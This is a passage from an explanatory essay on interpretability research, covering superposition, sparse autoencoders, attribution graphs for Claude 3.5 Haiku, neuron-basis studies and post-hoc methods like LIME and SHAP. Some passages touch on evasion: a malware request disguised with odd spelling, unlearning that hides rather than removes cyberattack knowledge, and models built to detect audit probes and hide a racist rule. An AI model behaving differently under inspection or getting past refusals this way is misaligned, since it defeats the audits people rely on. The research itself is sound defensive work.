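The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the text being in French.

Suppose a layer of a network has only four neurons, each either on or off, and represents each feature by turning on two of them. There are six possible pairs, so the layer can represent six features. French might turn on neurons 1 and 2, computer code 1 and 3, and recipes 1 and 4. Neuron 1 then responds to French, code and recipes, which looks like an arbitrary mixture. But a later neuron can still detect French by turning on only when neurons 1 and 2 are both on.

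Identifying features by which combination of neurons is on fails when two features occur together. A French text that contains computer code turns on neurons 1, 2 and 3, so the feature that uses neurons 2 and 3 also seems to be present. Such mix-ups are uncommon when the features are uncommon, as most are. Most texts, for example, are not in French and contain no code. The number of combinations also grows quickly. A hundred neurons have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

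*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemantic neurons are something researchers observe, and superposition is only one explanation for them. In the earlier example of height and age, both neurons mix the two properties, but there are as many neurons as properties, so nothing is in superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

If the superposition hypothesis is right, researchers should study features instead of neurons, but they first have to find those features. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. In that study of a small language model, according to Cammarata, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not guess what it did.

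Anthropic's researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a longer list of features, few of them active at once. Leaving out some added constants, it makes two calculations:

features = relu(encoder weights × activations)

rebuilt activations = decoder weights × features

Training adjusts both sets of weights to reduce

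loss = reconstruction error + λ × total feature activity

The first term penalises differences between the original and rebuilt activations. The second, weighted by λ, penalises having many active features. For the four-neuron network, an ideal sparse autoencoder would produce a list of six numbers, and only the one for French would be above zero when neurons 1 and 2 were on. Researchers don't specify the features in advance. They label each one afterwards, usually by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

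The two terms conflict, so the rebuilt activations never exactly match the originals. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this mismatch leaves error terms that nobody can interpret.

The features may also be too narrow. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during". They searched a list of features extracted by a related method for one that was active on all twelve, and found none. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and longer lists seemed to produce even narrower features. A broad feature can also miss cases because narrower features cover them, leaving researchers with, for example, a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles.

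Researchers may also learn little about a model from a readable list of features. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. These networks have learned nothing, so researchers need further evidence that a trained model uses the features they find in it.

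### From Dallas to Austin

The best evidence comes from changing a feature inside a model and observing what happens. Anthropic included this step in a method for tracing how a model produces a single answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram whose points are mostly features and whose arrows show how strongly one point affects another.

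Haiku contains layers of neurons, which process the information at each word, and attention layers, which move information between words. The method replaces only the neurons. Ameisen and colleagues describe the main steps:

1. Train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It takes what goes into a layer of neurons and predicts what comes out, using a long list of features. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active for each token.
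2. Fit it to one prompt. The researchers keep the original model's attention patterns fixed and add an error term wherever the transcoder gets something wrong, so that the output matches the original exactly.
3. Calculate the arrows. The strength of an arrow is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight that connects it to the second.
4. Simplify the graph. A program removes the parts that have little effect on the answer, and the researchers group similar features by hand.
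5. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completed with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first and then of its capital. Haiku might have done something similar, or it might have memorised the answer from a sentence in its training data.

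In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital", which makes the names of capital cities more likely. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both activate features that make "Austin" more likely. Some of the influence also skips intermediate steps.

The researchers tested this by changing each group of features in Haiku itself.

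| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | The Texas features weaken, and Haiku names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | The "say a capital" features weaken, but the Texas features hardly change |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Haiku gives answers that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

Researchers replaced the model's Texas features with California features taken from a second prompt, which mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. The answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, the capital of California. This is strong evidence for the Texas step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain the change. The researchers also swapped in places that are not American states, which sometimes required a larger change to the activations.

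In another case, Haiku had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. This surprised the researchers, who had expected Haiku to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. Changing these features at the line break altered the likely last word, but changing them later did not. The method is more convincing because it revealed something unexpected that experiments then supported. However, the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, so Haiku may not always plan its rhymes.

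### Three quarters of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from the successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some graphs fail because the important step happens in the attention layers. For example, when a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally". The model presumably attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt" the first time, but the graph doesn't show this. Ameisen and colleagues had the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph showed that Haiku chose B because B was marked internally as correct, but not how Haiku had identified 1945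 as the right year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns.

Error terms can also hide the entire mechanism behind an output. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capital letters, Haiku refused it. The researchers could not trace the refusal back to the request, because almost everything in the graph at the disguised words was an error term. Another problem is that the graphs normally leave out inactive features. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why Haiku answered a question, researchers may need to know why the "can't answer" features were off.

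Even a successful graph has to omit a lot to be readable. Ameisen and colleagues calculated how completely graphs of different sizes accounted for the influences on a model's answer to a prompt about an acronym, where a score of 1 would mean that no influences were missing or uninterpretable. A graph with 236 points scored 0.87, and one with 27 points scored 0.58.

Finally, a transcoder can reach the right output through different steps from the original model's. If researchers change a feature, the transcoder usually predicts the effect on the next layer reasonably well. But its errors build up over later layers, and the predicted size of the effect can end up far from the real one.

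### Back to single neurons

Training transcoders takes a lot of compute, and they are imperfect copies of parts of the model, so studying the original neurons would have obvious advantages. In 2026, Arora and colleagues found that neurons could do about as well as the features from sparse autoencoders.

They tested this on grammar, using Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta. After "The parents", for example, the model should give "are" a higher score than "is". The researchers looked for a small circuit of neurons that could produce this difference on its own. To test a circuit, they replaced every activation outside it with that neuron's average activation. They then calculated

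faithfulness = (circuit's score − baseline) / (whole model's score − baseline)

where the score is the gap between "are" and "is", and the baseline is the gap when every neuron is set to its average. If the whole model had a gap of 5, the circuit 4.8 and the baseline 0, the circuit's faithfulness would be 0.96. Here "faithfulness" means only that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. With about 200 neurons it was almost perfect, and averaging those 200 while leaving the others alone removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb.

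Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because the comparisons measured each layer's output after its last set of weights had mixed the neurons together. Measuring each neuron before this mixing made the circuits about a hundred times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap. Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment in a version of Llama. They found small sets of neurons that linked cities to states, and altering these neurons could change the model's answer.

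These results don't quite contradict Ameisen and colleagues, who had found that transcoders were clearly better than neurons. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoders and measured how few neurons could reproduce a behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues also measured how easy the parts were to interpret, and they acknowledged that neurons could still provide useful insights.

### Was the cat neuron really a mixture?

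In October 2026, Cammarata made a much more ambitious claim when he argued that he and others had misread the evidence. He had studied InceptionV1 at OpenAI and helped to popularise superposition, and was by then at Goodfire, an interpretability company. He still accepted that some neurons respond to a surprising range of things, but he thought those things usually had a sensible connection. For instance, the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

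Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, without changing its size or training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer had been easy to interpret, but in the new version 99% to 100% were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If networks mixed unrelated things when they ran out of neurons, these versions should have been the hardest to interpret.

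This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't have to produce arbitrary mixtures, at least in one kind of image network. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* examined AlexNet, the Toronto image network from 2012, and found that certain combinations of neurons explained it more completely and more clearly than single neurons did. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could attribute this result to its architecture too, but someone would have to retrain the network to test that.

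The simple neurons described earlier never have a negative activation. In many recent language models, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums together, so its activation can be positive or negative. The two signs, called the neuron's "poles", may have different functions. In Cammarata's main estimate for language models, based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available Chinese model, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

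Whether a neuron does one job depends largely on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one topic or three. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Its history during training explains the connection, but the mixture might seem arbitrary to someone who looked only at the finished neuron. Cammarata warns against treating the 90% as a precise measurement, and thinks it matters more why things share a neuron.

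The same news summary reports three critical reactions to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University said it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

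Potts had a point about the language models, because the essay gave a rough estimate with few details. Cammarata's colleagues published more systematic evidence a few weeks later.

### Describing and predicting neurons

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026). Its neurons are divided among many small sub-networks called experts, and each token goes through only a few experts. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts it went through to zero. This increased the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%.

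They then had AI agents write a description of what each neuron does and tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A second model used a description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then filled in activations simulated from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could repair.
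- The agents used the descriptions to write new text. It activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The third test is impressive because a description that only summarised the examples in the collection would be unlikely to lead to a stronger example. The first test is easier to pass than it sounds. If a neuron responds to Colorado, the description "American places" would also distinguish its passages from most random text. Researchers would have to compare passages about Colorado with passages about Utah to find out whether the neuron responds specifically to Colorado.

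Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one unrelated concept. One neuron they studied responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare second role involving tornadoes. Their descriptions of a neuron work best when it is strongly active, which is also when it affects the model most.

Later that month, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether the 92.2% result would hold for other models. It measured how many neurons each of 23 openly available models had to keep for every token if its loss could rise by no more than 2.9%. Within each family of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models had so many more neurons that the number they needed went up.

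| Family | Smallest and largest model (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Time at one second each, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 | 3.3 days |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 | 2.2 days |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 | 1.2 days |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 | 2 days |

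To explain a single token from the largest Gemma 3 model, a researcher would have to consider about 286,000 neurons, unless most of them turned out not to matter for that token.

inneratom-ai also found that the 92.2% figure leaves out neurons that every token goes through in Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues kept all of these. Once they are included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. If the neurons all compete for places in a single ranking, 12% are enough. That is still a small share, so the correction weakens the result without overturning it.

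### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest another reason why neurons have looked so confusing. Researchers have mostly studied what activates a neuron rather than how it affects the model. A neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to a running total that later layers use. The inputs that activate it may vary widely, but what it adds varies only in size and sign.

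One neuron in a version of Llama is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John, the author of one of the Gospels. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". An automatic description based on what activates the neuron didn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic answered three common objections to studying neurons. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them, so researchers don't have to work out what the outputs mean separately for each layer. The third objection was that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented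 concepts related to the fact, so a person could still interpret them.

### Why good labels are not enough

Cammarata could be right that 90% of neuron poles have one main job, and Hilton could still be right that researchers understand almost nothing about the best models. A label describes one neuron, while the model's behaviour depends on how thousands of neurons combine. This is true even of Network A, the earlier network that computes "exclusive or" with two neurons:

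output = relu(x₁ + x₂) − 2 · relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

When the inputs are 0s and 1s, the first neuron's activation is the sum of the inputs, and the second neuron's is the amount by which that sum exceeds 1. Changing the 2 to a 1 leaves both of these labels exactly right, but the output for inputs of 1 and 1 becomes 1 instead of 0. The network now computes "or", which is 1 if at least one input is 1.

Someone could label every neuron correctly and still not know what the network computes. With two neurons, it is easy to work out the rest from the number that multiplies the second one. With 286,000, many small effects may add up or cancel out, and the total may depend on neurons that each seem unimportant. Arora and colleagues' grammar circuits show that a few hundred neurons are sometimes enough to control a behaviour, but choosing between "are" and "is" is one of the simpler things a language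 model does.

Hilton's 0.01% is hard to check, because nobody has defined what would count as 1% of a model's workings. But ARC has a strict standard for understanding a network, and by that standard it does not fully understand even its network with 432 weights. If Hilton had a similar standard in mind, a complete set of accurate labels would amount to very little understanding, so his figure and Cammarata's may be estimates of different things. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Nanda similarly objects that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far.

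### What would a sufficient explanation predict?

An explanation is easier to judge by its predictions than by a percentage. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines the field as the search for causal and falsifiable explanations, so a good explanation has to rule out some possible results. In the Dallas example, a good explanation would have to predict at least three things.

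First, a full explanation would have to predict what happens after a change inside the model. The attribution graph does this roughly, because it correctly implies that replacing Texas with California will change the answer to Sacramento. But Ameisen and colleagues say researchers should ideally be able to predict how changing any feature, at any layer, would affect any other feature. Their tests mostly changed whole groups of features, usually at the layer where the effect was strongest, and looked at the direction of the effect.

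Second, an explanation would have to predict which other prompts the model handles the same way. The experiment with Oakland suggests that Haiku uses similar steps for at least one other city. A fuller explanation would also predict when the shortcut determines the answer, or what Haiku will do with Portland, which could be the city in Oregon or the one in Maine.

Third, it would have to predict mistakes and other behaviour that nobody has seen yet. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) proposes that an explanation should, at a minimum, help people predict what a model will do better than they could from the prompt alone. Anyone who reads the Dallas prompt can guess that the answer will be Austin. testingthewaters therefore asks Goodfire to try its methods on nonsense, on patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, and on prompts designed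 to get around safety rules. These tests matter because a 2.9% rise in average loss could hide much larger changes on unusual inputs.

The predictions would also have to be more accurate than those from a deliberately bad explanation. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each finding against clear alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. If a method finds an equally convincing circuit in a network with random weights, the circuit it finds for Dallas is weak evidence of how the model works.

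No current method meets all of these requirements for a large language model, and some researchers have turned to narrower goals. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks. The team now focuses on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model did something its developers didn't want.

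Neurons are already useful for some of this work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. These generally did better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as programs trained on labelled examples. They also examined models that developers had trained to forget dangerous information about cyberattacks. Most of the training methods they tested seemed to have hidden the information instead of removing it, which someone reading only the models' answers could easily have missed.

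## Can tools applied after the fact explain a single output?

Tracing an answer through a model's neurons takes access to the weights and a lot of specialist work. A doctor or a loan applicant is more likely to see a post-hoc explanation, an account of one output that a separate method produces afterwards without changing the model. Many of these methods perform feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. (The "features" in this name are parts of the input, such as a word or an applicant's income, and not the internal features that researchers look for with sparse autoencoders.)

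Attribution scores have exposed faults in models. But two models that follow different rules can get identical scores, and someone who wants to hide a biased rule can build a model whose scores don't reveal it.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a picture of which parts of an image affected a network's output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) described a way to make one for deep networks. A program uses backpropagation, as in training, to calculate how much a small change in each pixel would affect the score for a label such as "dog", but it leaves the weights unchanged. The pixels that would affect the score most appear brightest.

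A slope describes only the effect of a small change. If the score for "dog" is already close to its maximum, brightening one pixel may make no difference, even if the score depends heavily on the ears as a whole. Researchers have therefore developed many variants. Integrated gradients averages each pixel's slope along the path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image, then multiplies that average by how much the pixel changed. Guided backpropagation discards negative slopes as it works back through the network.

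In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the map each time. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. A map that explains what a network learned should look very different after either change.

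Plain slopes passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which highlights larger regions using one of the network's later layers. Guided backpropagation failed, and its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained network. With integrated gradients, people could still make out a bird after several layers had lost their learned weights, because the method multiplies by the image itself. However, the pattern of positive and negative scores had become unrelated to the original.

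*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that these results depend on the task. Its tests used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed these tests because its maps highlighted the right object for the trained network and looked different for a network with random weights. The original failures therefore don't prove that the method is always useless. Passing isn't strong evidence that it works, either, since a map can depend on the weights and still be a poor guide to how the network uses them.

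Even an accurate saliency map shows only which parts of an image mattered to the output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same, but someone who saw only the first might think it explained why the network recognised a husky.

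### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, works on any model that someone can run, without access to its weights. It explains one output by fitting a much simpler model to the original model's behaviour on similar inputs:

1. Divide the input into parts a person can recognise, such as the words of an email or patches of a photograph.
2. Make thousands of variants by removing parts at random. In a photograph, this means turning patches grey.
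3. Run the original model on every variant and record its outputs.
4. Give more weight to variants that are closer to the original input.
5. Fit a weighted sum of a few parts, perhaps ten, to those outputs. The weights in this sum are the explanation.

The fitting step minimises

total of closeness × (original model's output − simple model's output)²

over all the variants. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was 94% accurate on messages it had not seen, but LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Like Pomerleau's driving network with its grass, the program relied on a clue that would be useless elsewhere. Once LIME had pointed to the word, anyone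 could confirm the problem by counting.

Ribeiro and colleagues also describe cases in which LIME can't give a faithful explanation. If a model labels brown-tinted photographs "retro", no individual patch is responsible. And if the model's output changes in a complicated way even among very similar inputs, a weighted sum will fit it badly. Users can measure the fit, so they can at least tell when it is poor.

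### Shapley values

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP, now one of the best-known attribution methods. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payment among people who earned it together. SHAP treats the inputs as the people and the model's output as the payment.

Imagine that every input starts at a baseline value, and a program switches them to their real values one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in the output when its turn comes. Because this may depend on the order, the program averages the credit over every possible order. The Shapley value of input i is

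φᵢ = sum over all S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where n is the number of inputs and S is any group of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the size of that group, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S have their real values. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Suppose two models each take two inputs. The first outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1 ("and"), and the second outputs 1 if at least one is ("or"). The real input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The inputs can be ordered in two ways, so each order counts for half.

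| | "And" model | "Or" model |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both inputs at baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Credit for the input switched first | 0 | 1 |
| Credit for the input switched second | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each input | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output if one input goes back to 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both models get the same explanation, 0.5 for each input. But an applicant turned down by the "and" model could get a different result by changing one input, while an applicant turned down by the "or" model would have to change both.

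The scores also depend on the baseline. SHAP normally uses averages over typical data instead of a single point. If each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the Shapley values become 0.375 each for "and" and 0.125 each for "or". The models now get different scores, but a person who sees two scores of 0.375 still can't tell what rule produced them.

Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The baseline output and the scores must add up to the model's output, and a missing input must score zero. If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much in every situation, that input's score must not fall. These conditions are sensible for dividing a payment, but they don't guarantee that changing a high-scoring input will change the output.

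*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the formula solves a different problem from the one explanations are meant to solve. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives examples in which an input irrelevant to a prediction scores higher than a relevant one, which may score zero. Those scores were exact, so more accurate computation would not help. SHAP usually also has to estimate the scores, because the number of groups of inputs doubles with each additional input and passes a million at 20 inputs.

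### Scores that can't predict a change

A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital may want to know whether a model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that SHAP and integrated gradients can be no better than random guessing at answering such questions.

The reason is easiest to see in a model with one input. Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone, and gives 0.6 to an applicant earning £30,000 and 0.4 at a baseline income of £20,000. Income is credited with the whole difference, so its attribution is 0.2. The score might rise steadily with income, so that earning more would help the applicant, or it might peak at £25,000 and be falling by £30,000, so that earning more would hurt. The attribution is 0.2 in both cases, because it depends only on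 the scores at the two incomes.

The theorem covers every method that meets two conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, and if a model adds up separate effects, each input must get the score it would get alone. For any two ways a model could behave near a given input, there are two models that behave in those ways and get the same score. The proof assumes models flexible enough to allow this, which neural networks normally are, so it doesn't apply to simple models such as a weighted sum.

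A worst-case proof might not matter much if training never produced such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and moved individual inputs up and down by as much as 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. Plain slopes and LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, but every method they tried was close to guessing on images. They recommend instead deciding exactly what one wants to know and running the model many times with the relevant input changed.

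*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves another limit, with a computer-checked proof. Suppose a flu model could use either the date or the outdoor temperature, which change together. Training it twice might produce two equally accurate models, one relying mostly on the date and the other on the temperature. A ranking of the inputs that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so one that stays the same must be wrong about one of the models or leave the two inputs unranked. A hospital that retrains its model every month could therefore see its explanations change even if the diagnoses don't.

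### A biased model with innocent explanations

LIME and SHAP run a model on altered inputs, many of which look nothing like real ones. A record might combine one person's age with another person's criminal history. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used this weakness in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* to hide the bias of models they had deliberately made racist and sexist.

The researchers wrote one rule that used only race to predict whether a defendant was high-risk, and a harmless rule that used an invented input unrelated to race. They then trained a third program to distinguish real records from altered ones. The model applied the racist rule to records that looked real and the harmless rule to all the others. Real defendants would get racist predictions, while LIME and SHAP, which probe a model with altered records, would mostly test the harmless rule.

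LIME ranked the invented input first for every test record in the datasets on defendants and on crime in American communities. In a third dataset, on loan applicants, the hidden rule used gender, and LIME ranked a harmless input first in 91% of cases. The attack was less effective against SHAP. It removed race or gender from first place for 84% of defendants, 85% of loan applicants and all the communities. With two invented inputs instead of one, it succeeded for only 67% of defendants. The models built to fool SHAP also sometimes misclassified real records as altered ones, so they matched the biased rule on only 75% to 91% of real records.

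The attack requires someone who wants to deceive, so it doesn't mean that explanations of ordinary models are usually wrong in this way. It matters most when the company under inspection supplies the model. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. An auditor could probably also catch these particular models by comparing realistic records that differ only in race, because the model would apply its racist rule to both.

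### Six methods, several answers

A user who doesn't trust one explanation method can try another, but the second may contradict the first. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal where a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

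The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and four based on slopes. The amount of disagreement depended on the data:

- **Text.** For a network that sorted news articles by topic, they compared each method's 11 most important words. Most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of them in the same position.
- **Images.** LIME and SHAP ranked patches of an image in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical. Two of the slope-based methods ranked individual pixels with a correlation of 0.001, which is no agreement at all.
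- **Tables.** On data about defendants with only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave roughly opposite rankings for at least some people.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a model calculates 2x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10. Ranking the inputs by slope puts x₁ first, because the slopes are 2 and 1. Multiplying each slope by its input gives 2 and 10, which puts x₂ first. The first ranking correctly shows which input has more effect per unit, and the second correctly shows which contributes more to this total. But users rarely choose between methods on such grounds. When Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations and asked how they resolved such conflicts at work, 86% of the answers were either an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or an admission that the person had no solution.

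### "If your income had been £45,000"

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who is refused a loan but would have received it with an income of £45,000. To find such an explanation, a program searches for an input as close as possible to the original that gets the desired output, without having to explain anything about the model's weights.

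Counterfactuals distinguish the "and" and "or" models that got the same Shapley values. The output of "and" would have been 0 if the first input had been 0, while for "or" both inputs would have to change. Counterfactuals are also easy to check, because anyone who can run the model can enter £45,000 and look at the output.

But one refusal can have many counterfactuals. The same applicant might also have succeeded with a smaller loan or five more years in the same job, and a program needs a measure of distance to decide whether £15,000 of income is a bigger change than five years. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several options and considering which things they can change. A counterfactual also holds everything else constant, whereas a person who earns £15,000 more may have changed jobs to do it. Even a true counterfactual may reveal little about the rest of the model. The applicant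 learns that £45,000 would have been enough, but not whether the model treats other people the same way.

### The bird expert

People often find a sentence easier to understand than a list of scores. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) built a system that identified 200 species of North American birds and generated an English explanation for each identification. Its explanation for labeling a bird a western grebe might be that the bird had a long white neck, a pointy yellow beak and a red eye.

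One network identified the bird, and a second wrote the sentence. The second network received the species name the first had predicted and the first network's internal description of the photograph. It had learned to write from people's descriptions of birds, which were not meant to explain how a network had identified a bird. It was also rewarded when another program could identify the species from the sentence alone. None of this training rewarded it for mentioning what the first network had used to identify the bird.

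If the first network recognised grebes by the water around them, the second could still have written about the red eye. Having the species name made this more likely. The researchers point out that if the writing network mistook a red eye for a red eyebrow, the species name could lead it to write "eye". They acknowledged this limitation and called the sentences "justifications" to distinguish them from "introspection", which would describe how the system reached its answer. Someone who reads "because it has a red eye" cannot tell whether it is a justification or introspection.

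### Attribution for language models

Researchers have adapted these methods to language models, whose inputs are tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares several of them on six models. One masks each token and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes. Another replaces the token with a plausible alternative, which avoids giving the model text with an unnatural gap.

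For the earlier prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, such a method would probably give high scores to "Dallas" and "capital" whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step or had memorised the answer. The scores would therefore not distinguish between these two processes.

Testing the scores is also difficult. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses two common tests. One removes the highest-scoring tokens, which should make the right answer much less likely, and the other keeps only those tokens, which should preserve it. But a badly designed test can favour the wrong method. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that some tests use a token's score as the probability of keeping it. Such a test keeps more of the text when a method gives every token a higher score, and the method may appear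 more faithful for that reason alone. The paper proposes controlling how much text remains.

A language model may also not need the text in its prompt. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tested attribution on short biographies and found that removing the supposedly important sentences had a limited effect, because a model can write plausible text from what it learned in training. Scores assigned to parts of the prompt can't properly account for that learned information.

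Some researchers have applied SHAP to a model's internal features instead of its input. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the SHAP scores of 116 features from a sparse autoencoder with the effects of changing those features. The scores only weakly predicted how much each feature mattered (a correlation of about 0.26 with the size of the effect) and did not predict whether it pushed the output up or down (−0.05). The weights of a simple linear classifier predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

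### Models that need no separate explanation

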